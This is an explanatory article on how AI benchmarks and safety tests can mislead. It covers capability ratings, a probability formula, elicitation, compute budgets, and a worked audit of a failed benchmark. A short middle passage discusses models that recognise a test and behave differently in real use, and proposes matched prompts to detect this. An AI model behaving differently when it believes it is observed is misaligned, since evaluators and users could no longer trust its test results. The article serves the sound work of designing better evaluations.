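Another approach is to rate the questions themselves. Microsoft researchers developed one such method, ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), with Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València, and published it in *Nature*. ADeLe describes tasks and models in terms of the same broad set of capabilities, such as reasoning and subject knowledge. Researchers can then compare what a task requires with what a model can do, predict how the model will perform on new tasks and link its failures to particular weaknesses.

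Here is a simple invented version with two capabilities, each rated from 0 to 5. The model is at level 4 in deduction and level 2 in medical knowledge:

| Question | Deduction needed | Medical knowledge needed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of three patients was seen first? | 3 | 0 | Success |
| Which of two drugs is safe with a rare disease? | 2 | 4 | Failure, from lack of knowledge |
| Does a long set of ward rules contradict itself? | 5 | 1 | Failure, from weak deduction |

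The ratings suggest that the model failed the second question because it lacked medical knowledge, but in a "medical reasoning" benchmark the failure would look like poor reasoning.

Real predictions have to be probabilities, because models sometimes fail easy questions and pass hard ones. Kearns describes a standard formula for multiple-choice questions that depend on one ability:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

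Here *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, and *α* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With four answer options (*c* = 0.25) and *α* = 1, a model whose ability matches the difficulty (*θ* = *β*) has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 91% if *θ* is 2 higher and falls to 34% if it is 2 lower.

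A model can therefore have considerable ability and still score low on a set of hard questions, and a high score on easy questions is weak evidence that it can answer harder ones. But this kind of explanation depends on accurate ratings of what each question demands. If the raters overlook a demand, such as reading a blurred diagram, they will attribute the resulting failures to a weakness in one of the capabilities they did rate.

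### When a wrong conclusion is dangerous

Safety testers must decide whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone attack a computer network. If they wrongly conclude that it couldn't, a company may release it without adequate protection. Legal obligations can also depend on the result. Kearns notes that the European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on models with "high impact capabilities" and lists benchmarks among the ways to identify them.

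Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a certain kind of attack. A weak test detects this ability only half the time but never gives a false positive. If the model fails the weak test, there is still an 11% chance that it has the ability. If it fails a better test, which detects the ability 95% of the time and also never gives a false positive, the chance falls to about 1%.

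Better elicitation, which means getting a model to show more of what it can do, is one way to improve a weak test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recommends methods such as using software to guide a model through repeated improvements, or having several copies of the model criticise one another's answers. It warns that without these methods, testers may significantly underestimate what models and skilled or malicious users could achieve. The institute's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a July 2025 structured protocol for elicitation experiments and an October 2025 post on analysing transcripts, the records of what an AI agent did during a test. A transcript can show, for instance, that an agent had a working plan but lacked permission to open a file.

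The result also depends on how much computing testers allow. The UK's AI Security Institute explains that tests usually limit an agent's steps, time or spending, and that until recently raising the limit rarely helped because many models soon got stuck. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that higher limits raised success rates by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks, with especially large gains in cybersecurity and software development. Newer models benefited more than older ones, so a fixed limit can also make progress look slower than it is.

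*Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that testers report how performance changes with the amount of computing used and compare successive models on equal computing budgets. However, the institute acknowledges that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

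Generous elicitation can also lead testers to overestimate a danger. If they train a model on hundreds of similar attacks, they may teach it something an ordinary user couldn't get from it. The result is still relevant if attackers could do the same training, but not if they can't access the model's parameters.

Wrongly concluding that a model behaves safely is a different mistake, because safe behaviour depends on what a model does and not only on what it can do. A model might never help with an attack in a test because it misunderstood the requests or lacked the skill. In either case, the result gives no assurance about a more capable successor. Testers need to use requests that the model understands and could carry out to find out whether it would refuse.

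A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently in real use. Even a long run of harmless test conversations is evidence only about similar conversations. If the model treats obviously artificial conversations differently, it could behave harmfully much more often in real use.

Testers could also use a matched pair here, giving the model the same request once with obvious signs of a test, such as a made-up company name, and once without them. If the model behaves worse without the signs, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. If it behaves the same way, that is only weak evidence that the results are a good guide, because the testers may have left other signs in both versions.

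Testers should therefore give a model every reasonable chance to succeed when they test for a dangerous ability, and search for the requests most likely to make it misbehave when they test for safe behaviour.

### Checking a failed test

Suppose that a model scores 38% on the imagined deduction benchmark and people score 82%. The researcher who built it concludes that the model can't reason deductively. Another tester could examine that conclusion with seven checks, keeping each correction in place for the checks that follow. All the results here are invented:

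| Check | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Asks how the researcher chose them | 100 of the 400 are there because an earlier model failed them. The model scores 20% on those and 44% on the other 300. |
| Tools and limits | Looks for answers that were cut short | 30 of the 300 answers hit the output limit. With a higher limit, the score rises to 50%. |
| Comprehension check | Asks easy questions that depend on the same instructions | The model gets 39 of 40 right. |
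| Side skills | Asks the model to put 50 given answers into the required format | It makes mistakes in 7. When the tester accepts any clear answer, the benchmark score rises to 58%. |
| Several prompts | Tries five wordings chosen in advance | Scores range from 56% to 60%. |
| Matched version | Replaces the letters with trades and changes nothing else | The score is 79%. |
| Human conditions | Gives new people the original 300 questions and the model's instructions, without practice | They score 66%. The people who scored 82% had practised first. |

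Choosing the five wordings in advance prevents the tester from raising the score by searching for a better prompt, and reporting the full range of scores shows how much the result depends on wording.

The rules in the matched version must be new and arbitrary, so that the model can't answer from what it knows about real building work. People should take this version too. If their score also rises by about 20 points, the effect of the letters isn't specific to the model.

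In the original results, the model scored 44 points below people. Under more equal conditions, it scored eight points below them on the lettered questions, and its own score has a margin of error of nearly six points. The evidence now supports the claim that the model is much less reliable when the rules are about letters than when they are about trades, and that it may be slightly worse with letters than people who haven't practised. It no longer supports the broader claim that the model can't reason deductively.

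The 38% score would have been good evidence that the model was weak at deduction if it had stayed about the same on representative questions, with enough room to answer, in any clear format, under all five wordings, and with trades instead of letters.
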